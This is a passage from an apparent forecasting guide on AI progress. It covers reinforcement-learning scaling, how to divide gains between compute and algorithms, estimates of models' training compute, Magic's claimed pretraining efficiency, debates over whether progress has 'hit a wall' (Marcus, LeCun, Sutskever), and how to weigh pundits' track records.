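METR's data are harder to interpret. A commenter on the post noticed that horizons at an 80% success rate seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3. The 50% horizons showed no clear slowdown, but another commenter suspected that noise had inflated the latest ones. METR's tasks are now too short to determine whether growth has slowed.

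None of this completely refutes the catch-up argument. The post allowed until 2027 for a full return to the old pace. OpenAI's base models also started improving much faster in early 2026, which could have made up for slowing gains from RL. And if RL compute was still well below the limit at the start of the year, the catch-up may have lasted longer than expected. The simplest version of the argument, in which progress would already be slowing, looks wrong. But a forecaster should still keep some probability on a later slowdown, especially if the new pretraining gains also turn out to be a recovery of lost ground.

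### What to ask about the next jump

It helps to compare a new model with its predecessor at the same inference cost. Suppose the old model scores 50% at $1 per task and 65% at $10, and the new model scores 70% at $10. A launch chart could show a 20-point gain by comparing the new model with the old one's $1 setting, but the gain at equal cost is 5 points. The other 15 points may still be valuable to someone who can afford them, but the old model could already provide them. The comparison should use dollars as well as tokens, because a token from a larger model usually costs more.

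The gain may not carry over to work that a program can't check. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Those other tasks were still scored benchmarks, whereas for work such as legal advice or management, a forecaster needs blind comparisons by experts or records of work that people actually used. In 2025, Epoch considered it highly uncertain how well reasoning training would generalise to such areas.

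Researchers also dispute whether RL teaches models new ways of reasoning or makes them more likely to use those they already have. Cheng and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Most often, especially in mathematics, RL raised the success rate on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once. This supports the second view, because the trained model had become more reliable on a narrower range of problems. But on BoxNet, a task the Qwen model rarely solved before RL, training raised its success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

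The team also compared the strategies the Qwen model used before and after training. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same problem. Some of these strategies may not have been new, since a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. For a forecast, reliability may matter as much as novelty, because a model that can finish a job only once in a thousand attempts is of little use unless someone can easily identify the success.

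The most useful figures for judging how much further RL can be scaled up would be its share of total training compute in the new model and in the previous one. If RL used 2% of the compute, it could grow more than tenfold before matching the rest of training, but at 50% it already matches. Epoch warned that developers might also run short of suitable problems, or need so many experiments to find good ones that the cost of the final run understates the cost of progress. If a developer discloses none of this, a forecaster can still check whether the next two or three models stay on the steeper trend line.

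## Separate the effect of scale from algorithmic gains

A new model can beat its predecessor because its developer used more training compute, got more out of each unit of compute, or both. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the accumulated algorithmic gain, captures both. If a developer uses five times as much compute as a year ago, and its new methods need a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown 15-fold. Benchmark scores reflect only the combined effect, but a forecast for 2030 also depends on how much of the gain came from each, because compute and algorithms face different limits.

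Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites Epoch AI's finding that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020. Performance per dollar has grown only about 1.5 times a year, so spending on the largest runs has to grow about 3.4 times a year to sustain that growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost around $500 million to train. If spending kept growing at that rate, the equivalent run in 2030 would cost over $200 billion. Some of the past growth in compute also came from longer training runs, whose length grew about 1.5 times a year. If that continued for five more years, a run that now takes three months would take almost two years.

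The supply of chips is another limit. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, Epoch estimates that the peak 8-bit performance of all AI chips sold so far grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. A laboratory's compute can grow faster than that if the laboratory takes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* put OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% of the world total at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of five each year and the world's by 2.6, OpenAI would need every AI chip in the world by about early 2029.

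Algorithmic gains depend on research effort, which AI systems may increasingly supply. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's recent speed-up. thezvi records that a METR employee, posting in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, called compute efficiency "one very large component" of the acceleration in AI research.

There is less evidence that AI can find such gains by itself. METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best agent, with up to $10,000 to spend, sped up an already highly optimised program by about 1.5%. But the test didn't include models released in summer 2026 or people working with AI, which is how laboratories normally use it.

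### Dividing the growth

Compute and algorithmic gains multiply, so a forecaster has to take logarithms before dividing the credit. If compute grows by a factor g each year and algorithms gain a factor a, then

compute's share of growth = ln g / (ln g + ln a)

With g = 5 and a = 3, the share is 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.10), or 59%. With a = 6, it is 47%.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Compute's share |
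|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 70% |
| 3 times | 15 times | 59% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 47% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 41% |
| 50 times | 250 times | 29% |

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, a co-author of two of the main studies, gives a best guess that algorithmic gains are tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. That interval covers the whole table, so nobody knows which factor contributes more. Ho says his guess might change from day to day.

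### Estimating a closed model's training compute

Developers of closed models seldom disclose g either, so outsiders have to estimate it. The most direct method uses the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentiles). An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. At 40% utilisation, the two low figures give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the two high figures give 5.7 × 10²⁶. The high estimate is 4.6 times the low one, a gap equal to nearly a year of growth in training compute at the usual pace, and uncertainty about utilisation would widen the range further. The range is this wide even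 though Epoch had unusually good evidence for this model, including satellite images of the data centre.

Another way to estimate a model's scale is from its price and speed, since a larger network costs more to run and usually responds more slowly. GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token, and a set of technical notes titled *GPT-4.5* suggests that this is probably because of its size. But prices include profit margins, and size alone doesn't determine training compute. A network with ten times the parameters needs ten times the compute if it trains on the same amount of text, but 100 times if the text grows in proportion.

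New chips also change prices and speeds. Epoch estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip can serve about eight times as many agent requests at once as an older H200. In a test with the open-weight model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the throughput Epoch had estimated. Even so, a developer could cut its price several-fold without shrinking the model.

The remaining method is to look at a model's benchmark results and ask how much compute other models needed to do as well. This requires a formula that connects the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), used

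capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The paper's average k is 0.168. On its scale, which differs from the ECI's, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. If both had the same b, GPT-5 would have needed 28 times as much training compute as GPT-4.5 (e^((2.65 − 2.09)/0.168)).

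### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the benchmark method would have been wrong by a factor of at least 28. The method assumes that algorithms haven't improved, so it can't be used to measure how much they have.

Epoch's conclusion covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included.

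GPT-5 is still one of the clearest cases of algorithmic gain, in the broad sense that includes better data and post-training. If its training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, more training compute can't explain the improvement. But converting a 28-fold gain in just over five months into an annual rate would be a mistake, because much of it came from reasoning training that GPT-4.5 never received. Epoch AI gives an extreme example of the same mistake. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute and came out a month later. At that pace, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million times.

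No research institute appears to have published a comparable estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026, by October or in the weeks since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use, but not how much went into each model. One commentator, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5, possibly GPT-5.5 as well". That guess is too uncertain for a forecaster to rely on, because its author isn't sure which model it describes. Nobody outside the laboratories can therefore say how much of 2026's progress, or of the bend in OpenAI's loss series, came from larger training runs.

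### The main estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers have had to work mostly with older or open models.

| Study | Method | Fall in compute needed, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Scaling law with a time trend, 2012–2023 | about 3 times | 1.8 to 5.3 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability against compute and date | 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 times | 2 to 200 times (80% interval around an overall guess of 20) |
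| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | about 2.1 times | no simple interval |

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models and extended the Chinchilla scaling law. They treated a newer network as if it had more parameters than it really did:

effective parameters = N × e^(α′ × years since a reference date)

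"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models", which covers only pretraining, treats better algorithms as equivalent to having more parameters and more training text, and estimates the growth rates from data. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, but that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than algorithms had. The 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which means efficiency grew by about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Using updated data, Epoch later gave a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

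The main difficulty is that compute grows over the same period that algorithms improve. If the best model each year has better algorithms and five times the compute, the data fit a large effect of compute with little algorithmic gain about as well as a small effect of compute with a large algorithmic gain. The *Rosetta Stone* paper tried to avoid this problem by estimating k from families of models that Meta had trained in the same way at different sizes. It found only three suitable families, with four models in each. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and an algorithmic gain of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20 times. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 result less but found no good reason to exclude it.

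Parker Whitfill also objected that the 2024 study assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. If developers with more compute also have better algorithms, the study's formula misattributes some of the effect of one to the other. Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks progress of several times a year is likely because different methods all give that result, though many share the same weakness.

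### Gains that appear only at scale

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed individual improvements from a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate savings, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, predicted a gain of 21.7 times, but the actual combined gain was 7.9 times, evidently because the improvements overlap.

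The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. At a loss that small models could reach, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. At a lower loss, which takes more compute, it was 29 times as efficient. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, the gains were:

- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7 times from the Chinchilla team's better balance between network size and text
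- 2.6 times from everything else they included

Together these come to a gain of about 3,360 times since 2012, compared with the 22,000 times implied by the 2024 study. The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas came from developers using more compute with a few old ones.

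The measured rate of efficiency gains also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer from the same period.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws out what this could mean if AI automates research. The usual formula is C = A × T, where C is capability, A the quality of algorithms and T training compute. An extreme alternative is

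C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 100, so C is 10,000 under either formula. AI researchers then raise A to 1,000. C rises tenfold at once under the usual formula, but under the alternative it stays at 10,000 until the developer gets more compute.

The difference matters a lot if growth in compute slows. The next table assumes that the ECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that it now rises by 15 points a year while compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. In the last column, 88% of the algorithmic gain, measured on a log scale, rises and falls with growth in compute.

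| Growth in training compute per year | ECI gain if algorithms improve regardless of scale | ECI gain if 88% depends on scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 points | 15 points |
| 2 times | 9.9 points | 6.9 points |
| None | 6.1 points | 0.7 points |

The 0.7 figure is probably far too low. Gundlach and colleagues worked with networks of at most 29 million parameters, extrapolated over roughly five orders of magnitude of compute, and left out reinforcement learning. GPT-5 is a counterexample to any strict version of the theory, since it improved on GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun have made training 33 times as fast since May 2024 without increasing the scale, though some of their tricks may work only on tiny models.

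But the 2024 study doesn't rule out scale dependence either. Versions of its formula in which the effect of compute could vary fit the data nearly as well as the chosen version. A forecaster who expects a shortage of chips or power should therefore assume that algorithmic progress would slow somewhat too.

### Better data and distillation

Studies usually call any improvement that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress", but much of it may come from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) contrasts Llama 2, which was trained mostly on random web pages, with Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark measures that.

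Experiments by Patel and Han, which combined model designs and datasets from different years, support this view at small scale. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The estimate for both together is 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, well below the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give.

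They warn against dismissing work on model design, because its main benefit may have been to make very large training runs possible. Data quality may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Most of the datasets they tested were selected from the same web scrape, so developers can improve them only so much by selection.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, makes it harder to separate the effect of scale from algorithmic gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Suppose a laboratory spends 10²⁶ FLOP on a large model and 10²⁵ on distilling it into a small one that performs equally well. A study that counts only the small model's compute would find a tenfold gain in efficiency, although the laboratory needed 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP to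 produce it. The *Rosetta Stone* paper excluded models known to be distilled, but developers don't always disclose distillation.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Distillation also helps explain the highest estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it fits a line through the models that each reached the score with less compute than any before. The required compute fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line and by a factor of 57 in a weighted average across capability levels.

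The results for individual levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* attributed the result to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Removing them lowered the weighted average to 44 times a year but left the median at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter also pointed out that newer models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks and to use more inference compute. The median is the safer number, but neither figure corrects for these effects, so both probably overstate how fast training itself became more efficient.

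Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can copy methods, use a leader's output and know that the goal is achievable. The speed of catch-up matters for forecasting how soon many companies could build a dangerous model. A timeline for the first transformative system depends instead on how much further the leading laboratories could get with a given amount of compute, which nobody can observe directly.

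Comparing old and new methods by the compute they need may not make sense for a new capability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 by 2019. It cautioned that this figure may greatly understate progress, because 2012 methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to match the best results of 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* makes the related point that the share of progress attributed to algorithms depends on how hard the target is, ranging from very little for an easy target to nearly all for a hard one.

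Similar rates can also refer to different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Ho's estimate of 3 times a year with Dario Amodei's estimate of about 4 and one of 3 from a separate study by Gundlach. The last figure is about the cost of running models and, according to the post, mostly reflects distillation.

### Magic's claim of a tenfold gain

In September 2026 Magic, a company that builds coding models, announced in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its pretraining was over ten times as efficient as that of the leading open-weight base models. The figures are the company's own. If they are correct, a company without 100,000 chips used better methods to make up for much of its disadvantage in computing power.

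Magic trained models at four scales, up to about 10²⁴ FLOP, and measured their loss in bits per byte so that models with different tokenizers could be compared. It then calculated how much compute its method would need to match each competitor. On private code, the method matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1/48 of the compute. Across the tests of code, research papers and mathematical reasoning, the compute advantage ranged from 12 to 127 times.

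Magic sensibly used code and papers it had kept out of training and removed documents that overlapped with its training data. An outside firm, Fireworks, checked the results for the competitors' models, but Magic doesn't report a similar check of its own.

The size of a claimed efficiency gain depends on which model is used for comparison. Magic used Kimi K2 because the base model of the newer Kimi K3 wasn't openly available. It estimates that K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, so Magic's 31-fold advantage over K2 on code would be about 12-fold over K3, and its 16-fold advantage on mathematics papers would be about 6-fold. These conversions are rough because the 2.5 figure comes from a different test.

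Some of the advantage comes from choosing data for a purpose. Magic wants a model for programming and AI research, and its results were weaker in areas it cares less about, such as local news. The largest figure, 127 times, is for predicting solutions that Kimi K3 had written. A model trained on similar machine-written solutions would predict these better even if it were no better at mathematics, and Magic's description doesn't rule out such training.

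The method may also gain less at larger scales. On all three main tests, the last roughly tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by less than half as much as the one before. On code, the loss fell from 0.246 to 0.222, then to 0.202, and finally to 0.194. Uneven spacing between the runs could explain part of this, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that the advantage would hold in a run 100 times larger.

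Magic was comparing itself with other developers at about the same time, so even a real tenfold advantage wouldn't be a rate of progress. It would support Whitfill's objection, because two developers' algorithms could then differ by more than most studies' estimate of a year's progress. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use methods as efficient as Magic's. If they do, Magic has caught up with the frontier in pretraining efficiency but hasn't advanced it. Magic could make its claim much easier to assess by releasing the weights of its smaller models, so that others could measure the models' loss on text Magic has never seen.

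## Test a claim that progress has hit a wall

The claim that AI has hit a wall can mean at least six different things. One release can refute some of them and support others, so a forecaster should first find out which one the speaker means.

| Claim | What it predicts for the next large release | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss has stopped falling | A base model with far more compute predicts text no better than its predecessor | A clearly lower loss on the same held-out text |
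| Loss falls, but models don't become more useful | Lower loss and flat results on new tasks, even with equally good post-training | Better results on new tasks or real work |
| More scale isn't worth its price | A better model that the developer can't sell at a profit | Revenue that covers training and running costs |
| Good data has run out | Loss above the scaling-law curve, with no engineering fault to blame | A larger run that stays on the curve |
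| Reliability doesn't improve | Some success on harder tasks, but as many errors as before on ordinary ones | Fewer errors on tasks of the same difficulty |
| This kind of model can't reach general intelligence | Nothing definite | A generally intelligent model of this kind |

Cotra and Denain's finding that OpenAI's losses have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 refutes the first claim, at least for OpenAI and for now. The claim about data may be early. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* points out that a shortage of text wouldn't make the scaling law false, since the law only describes how loss depends on compute, but it could leave developers unable to use the law. The post predicts that text will be somewhat short at the compute levels of 2026 and very short by 2028 to 2030.

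It presents funding as a smaller concern. On its more optimistic projection, models in 2031 will use 200 to 400 times as much compute as those now deployed. If an investment bubble burst, that might fall to a third, which would remove only about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

### What Marcus claimed in 2022

Gary Marcus, now professor emeritus at New York University, made the phrase famous with his 2022 Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He had already written in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that the field "may well be approaching a wall" and that he had anticipated this in 2012.

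Some of the essay's claims have held up better than others. Marcus was right that scaling laws are only observations and might not hold forever. He also tentatively suggested that deep learning might already be nearing diminishing returns on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. That forecast was wrong about reasoning. One of his examples was that GPT-3 couldn't combine information from basic web searches, and three years later o3 could do this while reasoning. He was closer on truthfulness, since the newest models still make things up, though less often.

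He also argued that trustworthy AI would very likely need symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to codes that stand for things, as ordinary software does. Developers have since connected their models to search engines and code interpreters, so he deserves credit on this point. It is still unclear whether these systems will ever be trustworthy enough to satisfy him.

The replies at the time were mostly rude. In Fortune (2025), Marcus recalled that Sam Altman had asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic" and that Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, had joked that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* instead argued that for about ten years people had expected larger networks to stop improving, but they had kept improving.

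### From November 2024 to GPT-5

In November 2024, while the press was reporting OpenAI's trouble with Orion, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and was one of the most influential believers in scaling, so his statement carried more weight than the same claim from a sceptic. He also had a stake in the claim, because his new company had far less money than its rivals and would benefit if size mattered less. He didn't say that AI as a whole had stalled, and he added that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

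Altman replied, "There is no wall." Both men were largely right, because they were talking about different things. OpenAI's base models stayed nearly flat through 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, while its finished products improved quickly. Within days, Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* came close to this reading. It reported diminishing returns from making models bigger, but added that these might matter less than readers would think.

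Dario Amodei of Anthropic has defended the scaling view more broadly. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) quotes him in February 2026 restating his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods don't matter much compared with computing power, data and the amount of training. The jump from o1 poses a problem for this hypothesis, since most of it came from a new training method. He could answer that the method worked so well only because developers then scaled it up.

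Marcus considered the dispute settled when Altman renamed Orion GPT-4.5. Two weeks before the launch, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, Marcus (2025) inferred that the model had probably fallen short of what scaling laws implied. The loss values that OpenAI published in 2026 count against that. Marcus also correctly predicted that OpenAI would stop relying on pure scaling and build GPT-5 with longer inference and other methods.

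On the day GPT-4.5 launched, Marcus, in *Hot take*, called it "mostly a nothing burger" and GPT-5 "still a fantasy". OpenAI released GPT-5 after another 161 days. Marcus also wrote that pure scaling would hit a wall "or at least reach a point of massively diminishing returns". Hitting a wall and reaching diminishing returns are separate claims, and the second is compatible with the scaling law. He noted with satisfaction that one respected forecaster had moved his date for AGI later because of GPT-4.5, but the forecaster was probably wrong to do so.

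After GPT-5, the White House official Sriram Krishnan declared imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, Zvi (2025) accepted this if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. It was a bad inference for any longer period, because a model that lands on the trend line can't refute a forecast based on that trend. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, offered a better reading of the slowdown in pretraining. Transformer quotes him as saying that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

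By November 2026 hardly anyone was arguing that models had stopped improving. In *AI #196*, Zvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But the same newsletter calls AI writing "remarkably bad". People now argue mostly about what caused the gains, how far they extend beyond work that can be checked, and whether they can pay for themselves.

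### Marcus's case now

Marcus (2026) complains that people misremember his essay. He says he argued that scaling up language models alone wouldn't produce AGI and that developers would have to add symbolic tools. Developers have since added such tools, so he counts recent progress as vindication.

Marcus's main evidence is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published more than 500,000 lines of its source code. According to Infobae, researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus describes a central component of 3,167 lines, largely if-then rules with 486 branch points. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he concludes. "It's better because it is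 neurosymbolic," meaning it combines a neural network with explicit rules.

Changing the model while keeping the harness fixed, and then doing the reverse, shows how much each contributes. Counting lines of code can't show this, just as a car having far more parts outside the engine than inside it doesn't mean the engine contributes little. On ARC-AGI-3, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in an unchanged harness added 55 points, and OpenAI's preferred settings then added another 37. The model and the settings both clearly matter, but the settings mostly preserve the model's own reasoning and have little in common with hand-written rules.

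When Astra plays these games, it writes compact symbolic notes about each game's objects and controls. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of its surroundings. A defender of deep learning can cite the same fact as support, because a trained network produced those symbols without anyone writing them in by hand.

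The reasoning models are the hardest case to assign to either side. Their gains came from reinforcement learning rather than from "pure scaling", by which Marcus means pretraining ever larger networks. The programs that check answers during training are symbolic, but the finished o1 could reason without them. Marcus's present claim, that enlarging language models wouldn't be enough, has therefore held up much better than his title, which was about deep learning in general. But if every program that calls a neural network counts as neurosymbolic, any future success will count in his favor, and the claim doesn't help predict the next release.

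Marcus's doubts about reliability are easier to test. He accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance, but he called the robustness of its abilities "THE key question" and expected it to do best where answers can be verified. Naam's figures on work inside OpenAI support a moderate version of these doubts, since reliability on real tasks was improving, but more slowly than benchmark trends implied. Success at mathematical proofs doesn't count against Marcus, because software can check proofs line by line.

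His economic case has also become more prominent. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that competition has pushed prices down and that profits are still hard to make, and he cites a reported $10 billion cost for developing the Claude 5.5 models. In the six months to 13 November, Nvidia's shares fell 29% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 54%. He admits that high valuations lasted far longer than he had expected.

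Share prices are poor evidence about what the next model will be able to do, and Marcus himself links the fall partly to a change of leadership at Nvidia. They still matter for timelines because a developer that can't raise money can't keep multiplying its training compute. The price war hurts investors, but it also makes a given capability affordable to more people, which speeds up AI's effect on the economy.

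### LeCun's case

In 2022 LeCun laughed at the claim that progress had hit a wall, and he now calls language models a dead end. His view has changed less than it seems, because he still believes in neural networks and objects to training them mainly on text. He left Meta to build world models at a startup called AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), so he has a commercial interest in language models falling short, as Altman has in their success.

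His favourite argument is a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out:

text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

By age four, a child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models are trained on, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that AI will never reach human level by training on text alone, because text covers only a narrow, abstract part of what people know about the physical world.

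The sums are right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. What a person sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next, while text is a condensed record of what people found worth writing down. People blind from birth miss almost all of that visual data and still develop human intelligence, although they have touch, hearing and a body to learn with. Current models also train on images and audio, so they no longer learn from text alone.

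LeCun's claim would be more useful to a forecaster if he listed physical or spatial tasks he expects the next language models to fail. ARC-AGI-3 is a partial test of his claim. ARC Prize says that Astra beat human performance on 96% of the levels, but its turn-based games are very different from physical tasks such as working in a kitchen.

Even if LeCun is right, timelines may not move much. Thane Ruthenis, in a comment on Zvi's post, argues that language models will never be general intelligences. He compares them with Cyc, a $200 million project in which experts wrote down what they knew as 30 million assertions. The number of assertions grew exponentially, but general intelligence never appeared. Yet Ruthenis thinks models might transform the world within a decade without being AGI if their time horizons keep growing past a month. A timeline for transformative AI depends on the AI's effects,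 so the claim that models won't change society needs separate evidence from the claim that they aren't really intelligent.

### What a record of failed claims is worth

Suppose a commentator would announce a wall 90% of the time if there were one. If he also announces one after 10% of ordinary releases, his announcement has a likelihood ratio of 9, and a forecaster who gave a wall a 10% chance should move to 50%. If he announces one after 80% of ordinary releases, the ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and the forecaster should move from 10% to only about 11%.

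A long run of false alarms therefore makes Marcus's next announcement almost no evidence of a wall, but it doesn't make a wall less likely than it was before he spoke. Any new data he presents, such as a loss figure well above the scaling-law curve, would be just as informative as if it came from OpenAI.

The length of the trend is separate evidence, but weaker than it seems. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate by first assuming that every yearly failure rate is equally likely. After ten years without a breakdown, it gives a 1/12 (8%) chance of one in the next year and a 5/16 (31%) chance of one within five years. The rule leaves out everything known about chips, data and money, but it shows how the argument in Astral Codex Ten can support a prediction about next year's release much better than one about 2031.

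Predictions of imminent breakthroughs deserve the same treatment, and several have done badly:

- In 2016 the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Marcus replied in 2022 that not a single radiologist had been replaced. That isn't quite the claim Hinton made, but the consensus by then was that reading scans had proved harder than it looked.
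- In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In September Zvi put the share at about 40%, and lower for code in actual use. A commenter objected that Amodei might have meant only Anthropic's code.
- In early 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI". He gave no date, so nobody can score it.
- The podcaster Jason Calacanis said that robots would replace all of Amazon's factory workers and drivers before 2030. When somebody offered to bet against him, he answered with 2035.
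- In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected developers to be able to build what the company calls powerful AI by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027.

If an executive announces a breakthrough every year, each announcement has a likelihood ratio near 1, because he would probably have made it whether or not there was one. The same is true of a commentator who always sees a wall. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki's suggestion that an avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. The missed predictions of 2025 should lower the weight of that suggestion only to the extent that he shares the habits and incentives of the people who made them. His loss figures can be judged separately from his track record.

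Both camps could make their claims easier to score by choosing the tasks in advance. Marcus did this at the end of 2024, when he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on how AI would do at ten tasks. In September 2026 he knew of no system that had succeeded at any of them.

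## Read video generators and interactive world models

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's time horizon scores models that produce video. Such models still come up in arguments about timelines, largely because of a claim OpenAI made when it introduced its video generator Sora in February 2024. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) called scaling up video models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". The product page, OpenAI's *Sora* (2024), added that the ability to understand and simulate the real world would be an important milestone for AGI.

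OpenAI supported this claim with clips and no measurements. In the clips, people and animals often looked the same after passing behind something, and a man eating a burger left bite marks in it. OpenAI hadn't built in any rules about objects or three-dimensional space, so it credited these successes to scale. It also admitted that Sora got the physics of many basic events wrong, such as glass shattering.

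### How the two kinds of model work

To train Sora, OpenAI used one network to compress videos into a smaller set of numbers. It cut these into patches, each covering a small part of the picture for a short time. The patches serve the same purpose as tokens in a language model. OpenAI then added random noise to the patches and trained a second network to predict the clean versions using a text description. When a user requests a clip, this network starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. The network works on the whole clip at once, so the user can't change anything halfway through.

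An interactive world model has to produce each moment before the user has decided what to do next:

video generator: description → whole clip

interactive world model: frames so far + latest action → next frame

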